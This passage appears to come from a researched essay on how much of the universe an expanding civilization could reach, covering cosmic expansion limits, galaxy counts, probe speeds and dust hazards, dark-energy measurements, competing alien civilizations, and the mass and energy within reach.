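The exact figure depends on what the universe contains. Ord's appendix gives the present expansion rate, H₀, as 1/(14.4 billion years). Dark energy makes up 0.692 of today's energy density, matter 0.308 and radiation 0.000098, and space has no overall curvature. As space expands, matter and radiation thin out but dark energy does not. Writing the integral in terms of the scale factor instead of time gives:

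R = (c/H₀) × ∫ da / √(0.000098 + 0.308a + 0.692a⁴), from a = 1 to ∞

The integral comes to 1.145 and c/H₀ is 14.4 billion light-years, so R is 16.5 billion light-years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) gives 16.6 billion from almost the same inputs. R would be different if dark energy changed over time.

Light sent from Earth today can still reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light. Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away recede that fast, but light can reach those up to 16.5 billion light-years away. As the light travels, the space behind it expands, so its distance from Earth also grows faster than the speed of light. This allows it to catch up with those galaxies.

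### Seventeen billion galaxies, or two trillion?

A sphere with a radius of 16,500 million light-years has a volume of 1.88 × 10^13 cubic million light-years. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years:

1.88 × 10^13 × 0.0009 ≈ 1.7 × 10^10

An expanding civilization could reach about 17 billion galaxies. Ord calculates 17.5 billion and rounds it to 20 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain. The observable universe has 22 times the volume of the reachable region, so at the same density it contains about 400 billion galaxies.

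The observable universe is usually said to contain two trillion galaxies. That figure comes from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016), which is also where Ord found the density of 0.0009. Conselice and colleagues counted galaxies at each distance as they appear from Earth, while Ord's figure of 400 billion is an estimate of how many exist now. Light from distant galaxies has taken billions of years to arrive, so telescopes show them as they were when galaxies were smaller and more numerous. Many have since merged, so the two trillion includes many that no longer exist separately. Science News' *Cosmic census of galaxies updated to 2 trillion* describes the two trillion as galaxies that live "or have lived" in the observable universe.

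The figure of two trillion is also an extrapolation. Conselice and colleagues combined surveys that measured the number of galaxies of each mass, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it down to galaxies with only a million Suns' worth of stars (the Milky Way has tens of billions). At the greatest distances, the surveys were complete only down to about a billion Suns, so nobody has seen the great majority of the galaxies counted there.

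Later measurements suggest that two trillion is too high. In 2021 a team used NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, far beyond Pluto, to measure the faint background glow of the sky. *New Horizons Spacecraft Answers Question* (2021), a news release from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), reports that the team found only about half as much light as two trillion galaxies should produce, which implies that the unseen galaxies number in the hundreds of billions. This was still twice as much light as known galaxies could explain, but the team found no clear excess when it improved the measurement in 2024.

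*The Complete CEERS Early Universe Galaxy Sample* (2023) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found more galaxies from roughly the first 500 million years after the Big Bang than most models had predicted. This could raise a count made by looking into the past, but it provides little information about how many galaxies exist today.

None of these results directly revises the density of 0.0009. A revision might not matter much, because a more thorough census would mostly add faint galaxies that contain little matter. Ord points out that finding many more of them would raise the count but make the average galaxy less impressive.

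### The effect of speed

A spacecraft traveling at a constant fraction f of the speed of light covers f times the distance light would in the same time, so its reach is f × 16.5 billion light-years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the number of reachable galaxies is proportional to f³. At half the speed of light, a civilization could reach an eighth of the galaxies it could reach at light speed, or about 2 billion. At 10% it could reach a thousandth, or about 17 million.

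This rule becomes unreliable below about 2% of light speed, because the reachable region is then small enough for the uneven distribution of nearby galaxies to matter. Ord notes that a spacecraft slower than about 0.2% of light speed could not escape the Milky Way's gravity from Earth's position.

A craft also needs propulsion to hold a constant speed, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. A coasting craft's momentum falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor. By the time distances have doubled, a craft launched at 50% of light speed passes the galaxies around it at only 28%, while one launched at 99% has slowed only to 96%. Coasting the whole way can halve the distance a slow craft covers, and so cut the number of galaxies it could reach by up to seven-eighths.

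Craft can regain lost speed by stopping at galaxies along the way, refuelling and setting off again at full speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates that craft travelling at half the speed of light would reach 4.0 billion light-years with a single launch and 7.5 billion if they stopped every billion years, close to the 7.7 billion possible at a constant speed. Olson also finds that a civilization spreading in short hops, with each newly settled galaxy launching craft to its neighbours, would advance at a nearly constant average speed.

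A civilization on this scale could not stay in touch with all its colonies. Olson calculates that if it expanded at more than about 26% of light speed, most of the space it eventually settled would be too far away ever to send a signal home. Near the speed of light, the share would be seven-eighths. An AI that wanted distant galaxies only for a project at home would have no reason to settle beyond signal range and would stop at about 2 billion galaxies, while one that cared about what happened in the galaxies themselves would have a reason to continue.

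### Launching to every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send probes from a single solar system to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to sharpen the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is at all common. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

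Each probe would carry a *replicator*, a machine that uses local materials to build copies of itself and other equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a mass of 30 grams. An acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak tree, and data storage would add little mass, since a gram of diamond could in principle hold more than all the data in the world. They also considered a more cautious option, a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980.

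A launcher at home would give the probe its speed, but the probe would have to carry its own means of stopping. In the plan, it turns a rocket on when it nears its destination. The mass it needs at launch follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / (u/c))

Here m₀ is the launch mass, m₁ the mass of the replicator, v the speed it must lose and u the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated u at 57% of light speed for a rocket powered by antimatter, 8.4% for nuclear fusion and 4.0% for nuclear fission. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light with a fission rocket requires a launch mass of 31 tonnes, about a million times the mass of the replicator. Stopping it from 99% of light speed with the same engine would require a launch mass greater than Jupiter's. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each engine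 to a speed it could handle. They also considered a probe with no engine, which the expansion of space would slow.

| Engine for braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Greatest reach, in light-years | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
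| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The power would come from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which would provide power for faster mining. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that this process would take Mercury apart in 31 years. Their launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of what they receive.

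On arrival, each replicator would build another swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three rounds of copying would be enough to reach every star.

The six hours in the title refers to the option that needs the most energy of the four, and it reaches a fifth as many galaxies as the antimatter option. But the antimatter figure assumes that factories could make antimatter with very little waste, which is far beyond what physicists can do today. With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still short compared with the journeys. People confined to Earth's surface could not collect enough energy for the launches, since even six hours of the Sun's output equals about 1.5 million years of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

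The galaxy counts are far lower than the f³ rule gives with Ord's density.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies by the f³ rule | Armstrong and Sandberg's count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 billion | 116 million | 18 |
| 80% | 8.7 billion | 762 million | 11 |
| 99% | 16 billion | 4.13 billion | 4 |

Part of the gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg used an estimate of 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord's density also includes faint ones. This accounts for a factor of about 2.2 in every row. (Their stated density gives counts about 10% lower than the ones they printed, which is too little to matter here.) They also used older measurements of the expansion, which put the limit for light at 15.4 billion light-years instead of 16.5 billion and lower the counts by about another fifth.

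The rest of the gap comes from coasting. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets and slow down on the way, which reduces the number of galaxies they can reach by a factor of about seven at 50% of light speed, four at 80% and one and a half at 99%. A civilization that stopped to refuel could recover nearly all of this loss. The difference in galaxy density, by contrast, has little effect on the resources within reach, because the faint galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg left out hold so little of the matter. Ord's count of 20 billion is a little over two orders of magnitude higher than their lowest count.

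### Could the probes survive the trip?

In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, a talk about the paper, Armstrong called it "easy" to colonize every galaxy we could ever reach, and asked the audience to notice the quotation marks. The main objections concern dust, radiation, braking and the length of the journey.

At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. No laboratory can accelerate dust to such speeds, so nobody has tested what happens. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) argues that no adequate theory of these collisions exists either, and that a fast spacecraft may need a thick, heavy shield at the front. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that dust would melt and crater a spacecraft's surface even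 on the short trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

These studies deal with travel between stars, where dust is much thicker than it is between galaxies. *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"* (2010) estimates that a craft moving at 10% of light speed would lose about 5 kg of shielding per square metre over six light-years. That seems manageable, but a flight to another galaxy would be faster and vastly longer. One proposed defence is to fly a cloud of fine dust just ahead of the craft, so that larger grains break up before they reach it. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) traces this idea to a design from the 1970s. The cloud would only suit a fairly large craft. Very light probes would have to be narrow, and their builders would have to send many and accept losses.

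Armstrong and Sandberg relied on numbers too. If a probe with a front of area A travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is about:

N = exp(dAρ)

They assumed each probe had a front of only one square centimetre. For the most distant galaxies, dAρ is about 3.4, which means launching 31 probes, and they rounded this up to 40. They believed they had probably overestimated the dust, but still listed it among the weakest parts of the plan. They warned that even leaving the Local Group would become problematic if there were ten times as much large dust.

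Dust is a serious concern for the furthest galaxies, because ten times as much of it would raise the number of probes needed per galaxy from 31 to about 700 trillion. By the same formula, forty probes per galaxy would be enough out to about 1.4 billion light-years, even with that much dust. If a civilization divided the longest journey into ten equal legs, it would need only about 31 probes for each leg, since the survivors could build replacements at every stop.

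The narrow front is less plausible for the heavier probes, since a 35-tonne block of solid uranium with a front of one square centimetre would be 18 km long. A heavy probe with a more practical shape would hit far more dust, but it could also spare some mass for a shield. Sandberg finds that the need to brake usually limits the speed of heavy probes more than dust does.

Gas is also a problem, because at these speeds hydrogen atoms act as intense radiation. Sandberg calculates that a craft moving through the gas between stars at about 87% of light speed would receive 46,000 W on each square metre of its front, about 34 times the strength of sunlight above Earth's atmosphere. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) warns that such radiation could damage a small probe's electronics within hours, and that the shield might have to weigh hundreds of grams or more. An unshielded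 30-gram replicator might therefore never leave the Milky Way. If it had a 300-gram shield that the rocket also had to brake, the launch mass would rise elevenfold, and the six hours would become just under three days. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest launching from staging points a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the galaxy, where there is much less gas and dust.

*Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* also objects that gram-sized probes have no way to stop, so they could only fly past their targets. This is a strong objection to current proposals for pushing tiny craft to nearby stars with lasers, but a weaker one to Armstrong and Sandberg's design, in which most of the probe's mass is for braking. That mass, however, depends very steeply on the engine's efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a fission rocket could use 90% of the energy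 theoretically available from uranium, and admitted that this was perhaps their least conservative assumption. If the engine were half as efficient, the 31-tonne probe would grow to nearly 10,000 tonnes, though launching the whole fleet would still take less than six days of the Sun's output. They also left out methods that might need little or no fuel, such as a *magnetic sail*, which would slow the probe by pushing against the magnetic field of the target galaxy.

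Long travel times would remain a problem even with replacement probes and extra fuel. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group according to Olson, is about 6 million light-years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take about 12 million years to get there. The longest direct flights in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would last more than ten billion years. At 99% of light speed, time on board would pass about seven times more slowly, but the probe's contents would still have to survive for more than a billion years.

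Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a payload able to stay inert on a trip between stars could probably stay inert on a longer one. This is not very convincing, since a trip to a neighbouring star at these speeds takes only years or decades, and a payload that survives that long may well not survive for millions of years. Ord suggests tougher materials, self-repair and sending several craft at once. Short hops would also help, because each probe would only have to last until the next galaxy, where it could build a new copy of itself. Known physics doesn't seem to rule out a machine that works after ten million years, but nobody has shown how to build one.

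Armstrong and Sandberg count more than 2.5 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago, at half the speed of light, could have reached us by now. We have seen no such probes. This may be evidence that travel between galaxies is much harder than the calculations suggest, but we would also see none if no civilization had ever existed in those galaxies to launch them.

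## What could shrink or enlarge the reachable region

The radius of 16.5 billion light-years depends on dark energy keeping a constant density forever. If dark energy is fading, as some recent measurements suggest, the reachable region could be much larger, perhaps without limit. The count of 20 billion galaxies also depends on no other civilization reaching them first. If others are expanding too, a civilization from Earth might hold only a thousandth of the region or less.

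### How dark energy sets the limit

Cosmologists describe dark energy by its *equation of state*, w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. As space expands, dark energy's density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor. In the standard model w is exactly −1, so the exponent is zero and the density stays constant. Ordinary matter has almost no pressure, so its w is effectively 0 and its density falls as a^−3, in inverse proportion to volume.

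To find the reach for another constant value of w, we replace 0.692a⁴ in the earlier integral with 0.692a^(1−3w):

R = (c/H₀) × ∫ da / √(0.000098 + 0.308a + 0.692a^(1−3w)), from a = 1 to ∞

The integral has a finite value only if w is below −1/3, which is also the condition for the expansion to keep accelerating. Ord divides the possibilities at −1/3 and −1. Keeping Ord's other inputs the same gives these results:

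| w | Long-run expansion | Greatest reach, in light-years | Change in volume, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | Faster than exponential | 14.3 billion | −0.2 |
| −1 | Exponential | 16.5 billion | 0 |
| −0.9 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 19.4 billion | +0.2 |
| −0.8 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 23.7 billion | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 67 billion | +1.8 |
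| −0.4 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 171 billion | +3.0 |
| −1/3 or above | Not accelerating | No limit | No limit |

The reachable region would be similar to the standard model's if dark energy's equation-of-state parameter were near −1, but at −0.4 it would have about 1,100 times the standard volume. Ord expects roughly similar results for all values between −1 and −1/3, because the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Much of the gain at −0.4 would come very late, since light would need more than ten trillion years to cover even half of the larger region's radius.

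If w stayed below −1, dark energy would grow denser as space expanded and eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a *Big Rip*. At w = −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years. The reachable region would shrink by only a third, but the Big Rip would destroy the smallest stars trillions of years before they ran out of fuel.

If w were above −1/3, light could eventually reach any galaxy. Ord doubts that this would provide unlimited resources, because many physicists suspect that most matter will eventually decay. Travellers who arrived after that would find only scattered particles, and collecting them might take more energy than the particles could provide.

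### Is dark energy fading?

The main evidence comes from DESI (the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, about 500 million light-years today. Astronomers measure how long this distance appears at different points in cosmic history to work out how fast space was expanding.

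In 2025 the DESI team published results from almost 15 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic centres). The team compared the standard model with one in which w changes as space expands:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how it changes. The standard model has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

Physicists measure the strength of such evidence in *sigmas* (σ). If the standard model were right, chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. The usual threshold for a discovery is 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, puts the disagreement between DESI's data alone and the standard model at 2.3σ. Adding data from the *cosmic microwave background*, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, raised it to 3.1σ.

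The DESI team also added measurements of *type Ia supernovae*, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance. The result depended on which of three supernova catalogues they used. Other astronomers have since revised all three, as Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supernovae Unite*.

| Supernova catalogue | Significance in 2025 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
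| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The revisions to Pantheon+ and Union3 corrected the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies. For the Dark Energy Survey (DES), astronomers improved the brightness calibration and the correction for dust. Camilleri and colleagues combined the Pantheon+ and DES data into a single catalogue of 2,884 likely supernovae. Together with DESI and microwave background data, the combined catalogue favours a changing w at 3.3σ.

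The revisions removed the strongest result but brought the catalogues into closer agreement. In *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for how w might change and again found a significance of around 3σ with the revised DES data. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one particular formula.

Several critics, including the cosmologist George Efstathiou, questioned whether astronomers had measured nearby and distant supernovae consistently. Members of the DES team replied that most of the apparent mismatch came from justified improvements to their methods, and that critics had ignored a correction for supernovae too faint to detect. *Calibration-independent consistency test of BAO and SNIa data* (2026) describes a separate problem, a disagreement of about 3σ between the original DES supernova data and DESI data over some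 distances.

The combined result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Revising the DES catalogue changed the evidence from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but reduced the combined significance by 1σ. The strength of the evidence also depends on the statistical method. A model with a changing w has two extra numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data, and Bayesian methods penalise this flexibility. Using such a method, Camilleri and colleagues find only a weak preference for changing dark energy.

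DES's six-year analysis, which assumed a constant w, gives w = −0.981 with an uncertainty of about 0.02 when combined with other measurements, according to AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is close to the standard model's value of −1, and if w is constant, the reachable region's volume is probably within 0.1 orders of magnitude of the standard figure. But w could also average close to −1 if it used to be below −1 and is now above it, as Wang and colleagues find.

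Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, calls herself "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). The evidence seems to justify taking fading dark energy seriously, but not replacing the standard model yet. DESI's full five-year analysis, with over 47 million galaxies and quasars, should appear in 2027. The first major data set from Europe's Euclid space telescope was released in November 2026, but the products needed for cosmology will not follow until June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

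### What fading would do to the reach

Camilleri and colleagues' best fit has w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. If the formula held forever, w would rise above −1/3 in about 11 billion years, by which time distances would have nearly doubled. Dark energy would then fade to almost nothing, and the limit on how far light can travel would disappear.

The extra territory would take a long time to reach. At Ord's expansion rate, light leaving Earth now would pass the standard limit of 16.5 billion light-years after about 33 billion years. It would reach twice that distance, which encloses eight times the volume, after roughly 115 billion years. Reaching ten times the standard limit, which encloses 1,000 times the volume, would take about two trillion years.

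This is a long way to extrapolate from data about the past. The formula conveniently summarises measurements, but it is not a theory of what dark energy is. If w stayed at −0.86 from now on, the reach would be 20.9 billion light-years and the volume about twice the standard figure, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Both futures fit the same measurements, so we cannot determine the region's size from DESI's results, even if w really is changing.

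Dark energy could also change so that space collapses in a *Big Crunch*, which Schilling describes as a remote possibility. A collapse would enlarge the reachable region, because light covers more comoving distance each year when space is smaller. If the collapse mirrored the past expansion, light would cover 46 billion light-years after the universe shrank back to its present size. That distance alone would give the region at least 22 times the standard volume, a gain of 1.3 orders of magnitude. But light would cover 19 billion of those light-years in the last billion years before the end, so travellers who reached the furthest galaxies would have little time to use them.

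### The disagreement over the Hubble constant

Astronomers also disagree about how fast space is expanding now, a rate called the *Hubble constant*. Measurements based on the microwave background give about 67 km/s for each *megaparsec* (3.26 million light-years) of distance, while those based on supernovae and pulsating stars in nearby galaxies usually give about 73. Cosmologists take the gap seriously because it may mean that the standard model is missing something.

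Whether the Hubble constant is 67 or 73 km/s per megaparsec makes little difference to the reachable region. If the proportions of matter and dark energy stay the same, the reach is inversely proportional to the constant, so it would be 16.7 billion light-years at 67 and 15.3 billion at 73. The higher value would make the volume about a fifth smaller, or 0.1 orders of magnitude. The number of reachable galaxies would change even less, because astronomers use the Hubble constant to calculate most galaxies' distances, and a higher value puts the same galaxies closer together.

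### If other civilizations are expanding

Even if the reachable region were unlimited, one civilization might not get unlimited galaxies. Ord notes that in an infinite universe, other civilizations would arise somewhere as long as the chance of one arising on any given planet was above zero. Their territories would eventually meet on all sides. In the standard model, a civilization that exists now could compete for galaxies within our reach only if it were within 33 billion light-years of us, twice the radius of the affectable universe.

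The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors estimated how much space each civilization would get in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their *grabby aliens* expand quickly, visibly change the places they take, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model has three inputs:

- **The number of hard steps.** Intelligent life may depend on several very unlikely events, such as the origin of life itself. With n such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows as t^n. If n is 6, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. The authors estimated n from the timing of major events in Earth's history.
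- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, but we can't see any. The authors therefore infer that grabby civilizations expand at a large fraction of light speed, so that we would see most of them only shortly before they reached us.
- **The overall rate at which they appear.** The authors assume that humanity's date of arrival is typical of the dates when grabby civilizations arise, which fixes how common they must be.

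The main argument for the model is that humanity seems to have arrived early. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if life can develop around them, most civilizations should appear far in the future. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because they would soon fill the universe and leave nowhere for later civilizations to arise.

This argument is weaker if most planets around small stars are uninhabitable, because humanity may then not be early at all. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, notes that their habitability is still controversial.

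Hanson and co-authors estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That is about 670 to 200,000 times fewer than Ord's 20 billion. Our descendants would meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

### Olson's estimates

Olson uses a similar picture of civilizations that appear at random and expand at the same speed. The fraction of space that none of them has reached is:

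g = exp(−αv³s)

The product αv³s is the average number of civilizations that could have reached any given place if none blocked another. Here α is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, v is their speed as a fraction of light speed, and s combines how the rate of appearance varies over time with how far light could have travelled since each civilization began. In Olson's units, s is 1,268 today and 207,986 in the infinite future.

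Olson estimates α from our own existence, using the *self-indication assumption*, which favours theories on which more observers in our situation would exist. A higher α implies more civilizations like ours, but if α were too high, expanding civilizations would have filled our galaxy before we appeared. Taking both effects into account, Olson finds that the chance of at least one expanding civilization being visible is 1 − v³. If they expand at half the speed of light, that chance is 87.5%, and the expected number visible is seven.

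Astronomers have found no such civilization, though they have searched only a tiny part of the universe. The largest search described by Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, covered about 100,000 nearby galaxies. Suppose a thorough survey of the whole sky also found none. On Olson's model, the average estimate of α would then be 1/1,268. At half the speed of light, about 20 civilizations would eventually be able to reach any given place:

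207,986 / 1,268 × 0.5³ ≈ 20

If competing civilizations divided the space evenly, each would hold about a twentieth of what it could have reached alone, a loss of 1.3 orders of magnitude. At 90% of light speed, about 120 civilizations would compete for each place, and the loss would be 2.1 orders of magnitude. In both cases each would end up with about 100 million galaxies, because faster craft reach more galaxies but also meet more competitors. These estimates of the loss are probably too high, because some competitors would never arise if others had already settled their home galaxies.

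Olson suggests that the weakest part of this argument is the self-indication assumption. It favours theories with more observers so strongly that someone who accepted it could keep betting on plentiful life despite strong experimental evidence against it. Olson's 2018 study instead treats humanity as a random pick from all civilizations at our stage. In nearly all of its 81 scenarios, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilization is at least about 250 million light-years away. If civilizations expand at 90% of light speed, we would see fewer than one on average. Seeing none is therefore only weak evidence that nobody else is expanding.

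Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculates that the territory of the nearest visible expanding civilization would typically cover about 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. Astronomers might therefore improve their search by looking for a large patch of galaxies that all look unusual, instead of examining every galaxy separately.

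### The chance that we are alone

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we may well have no competitors. People often estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. They usually choose one number for each factor, even when the true value could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower.

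A simplified example from the paper shows why this can mislead. Suppose a star's chance of producing a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should therefore contain about 100 civilizations on average. But if several factors are close to zero, the galaxy will probably contain none. Across all combinations of values, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about 21%.

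"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges intended to reflect current scientific uncertainty, and estimates a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. A civilization existing today could compete for the galaxies within our reach only if it were within 33 billion light-years of us. The observable universe includes everywhere within that distance, so if we are alone in it, no civilization existing today could compete for those galaxies.

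New competitors could appear later. Ord calculates that reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years even at light speed, which leaves plenty of time for life to arise in them. But if only one civilization has appeared so far among hundreds of billions of galaxies, later ones may also be rare. In that case, competition might reduce our share by much less than a factor of ten.

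These estimates differ mostly over what we can infer from our own existence. Hanson and co-authors treat our date of arrival as typical, and Olson's 2020 paper favours theories with more observers like us. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord rely mainly on uncertainty about how life begins and develops. No observation yet shows which approach is best, so a loss of anywhere from zero to about five orders of magnitude seems possible.

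### What would lie empty otherwise

Other civilizations, if they exist, might settle many of the galaxies that a civilization from Earth could have held, so those galaxies would not necessarily lie empty if Earth's civilization stayed at home.

In Olson's model, a civilization expanding from Earth at half the speed of light could reach about 2 billion galaxies and might hold about 100 million of them. If α equalled its average estimate after the unsuccessful survey, other civilizations would leave only about one part in a billion of space untouched, or two or three of the 2 billion galaxies.

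But α could be much lower than the average estimate, which would make expanding civilizations much rarer. Allowing for this uncertainty, Olson's formula gives an expected untouched fraction of about 5%, or roughly 100 million galaxies, mostly because of this possibility. At 90% of light speed, the expected fraction falls below 1%, 2.1 orders of magnitude less than the whole reachable region.

The right total to compare a terrestrial reservation against depends on the question. Earth's share of all the matter in the affectable universe is the same no matter who controls the rest. But by staying on Earth, humanity would lose only what its civilization could have held, which might be several orders of magnitude less than the whole region. The decision to stay would leave unused only the galaxies that no one else would reach. If we are alone and no one else ever appears, those are all the galaxies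 within reach.

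## How much usable matter and energy the reachable galaxies hold

The affectable universe contains about 10^53 kg of mass and energy, equivalent to roughly 10^70 J. About 5% of this is ordinary matter, and about 6% of that is in stars. A civilization that used only starlight would get less than 4 × 10^64 J from the whole region. Dropping the stars into black holes could yield dozens of times more.

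### From a density to a mass

To weigh the region, we multiply its volume by the average density of everything in it. In a universe without overall curvature, that density follows directly from the expansion rate H₀ and the gravitational constant G. Cosmologists call it the *critical density*:

ρ = 3H₀² / 8πG

1. Ord's expansion rate of 1/(14.4 billion years) is 2.20 × 10^-18 per second, so ρ is 8.7 × 10^-27 kg per cubic metre. That is about five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.
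2. A sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years has a volume of 1.59 × 10^79 cubic metres.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 × 10^53 kg. By E = mc², this is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^70 J.

By Ord's inputs, 69.2% of this is dark energy and 30.8% is matter. *The Multi-Scale Multi-Phase Circumgalactic Medium* (2024) puts ordinary matter, made of atoms, at 4.9% of the total and notes that three independent kinds of observation give similar values. The rest of the matter is dark matter.

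| Component | Share of the total | Mass | Energy equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy | 69.2% | 9.5 × 10^52 kg | 8.6 × 10^69 J |
| Dark matter | 25.9% | 3.6 × 10^52 kg | 3.2 × 10^69 J |
| Ordinary matter | 4.9% | 6.8 × 10^51 kg | 6.1 × 10^68 J |
| Total | 100% | 1.4 × 10^53 kg | 1.2 × 10^70 J |

These amounts are for today. As space expands, the amount of matter in the region will stay the same, but the amount of dark energy will increase, because its density is constant in the standard model. When the distances between the galaxies have doubled, the region containing them will hold eight times as much dark energy.

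### Where the ordinary matter is

*The Cosmic Energy Inventory* (2004), by the cosmologists Fukugita and Peebles, estimates the average density of some 40 forms of matter and energy. For stars, they multiplied the measured light from galaxies by the mass of stars needed to produce each unit of light. Averaging their result with another team's, they found that stars contain 6.0% of ordinary matter, give or take 1.3 percentage points. This figure includes the white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes left by dead stars, and *brown dwarfs*, objects too light to sustain hydrogen fusion.

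Their largest entry, thin ionized gas outside galaxies and rich clusters, was much less certain. They assigned it about 90% of ordinary matter, mainly because the total had to add up, and astronomers could see only part of the gas. As recently as 2025, *Constraining the Baryon Fraction in Extragalactic Diffuse Ionized Gas* described roughly 30% of ordinary matter as unaccounted for in the usual tallies.

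Astronomers have since used fast radio bursts, which are flashes of radio waves lasting about a thousandth of a second, to find the missing gas. The bursts come from distant galaxies, and free electrons along the way delay their lower frequencies more than their higher ones, so the delay shows how much ionized gas a burst has crossed. In *A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons*, Connor, Ravi and colleagues (2024) analyzed 69 bursts from galaxies at known distances and found that about 94% of ordinary matter is diffuse ionized gas, which is enough to account for all the missing gas.

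They also estimated how much of the gas lies in *haloes*, the clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies and clusters. Gas in haloes adds a fairly random amount to the delay, because a burst may cross several haloes or none, whereas gas spread between haloes delays every burst. None of the bursts beyond the nearest galaxies had a very short delay for its distance, so most of the gas must lie between the haloes.

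| Form of ordinary matter | Fukugita and Peebles | Connor and colleagues | Mass, using the newer shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas outside haloes | 36% | 76% | 5.1 × 10^51 kg |
| Gas around individual galaxies | 53% | 8% | 5 × 10^50 kg |
| Hot gas in clusters and groups of galaxies | 4% (clusters only) | 9% | 6 × 10^50 kg |
| Stars and their remnants | 6% | 4% to 7% | 4 × 10^50 kg |
| Cold gas inside galaxies | 1.7% | 1.1% | 7 × 10^49 kg |

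The two censuses give similar amounts for stars but not for gas near galaxies. Fukugita and Peebles assumed that gas and dark matter were spread in much the same way, which would leave about half of all ordinary matter close to galaxies. Connor and colleagues conclude that exploding stars and energetic black holes have driven most of that gas away or kept it from falling in. If so, a civilization would find less gas to collect near galaxies.

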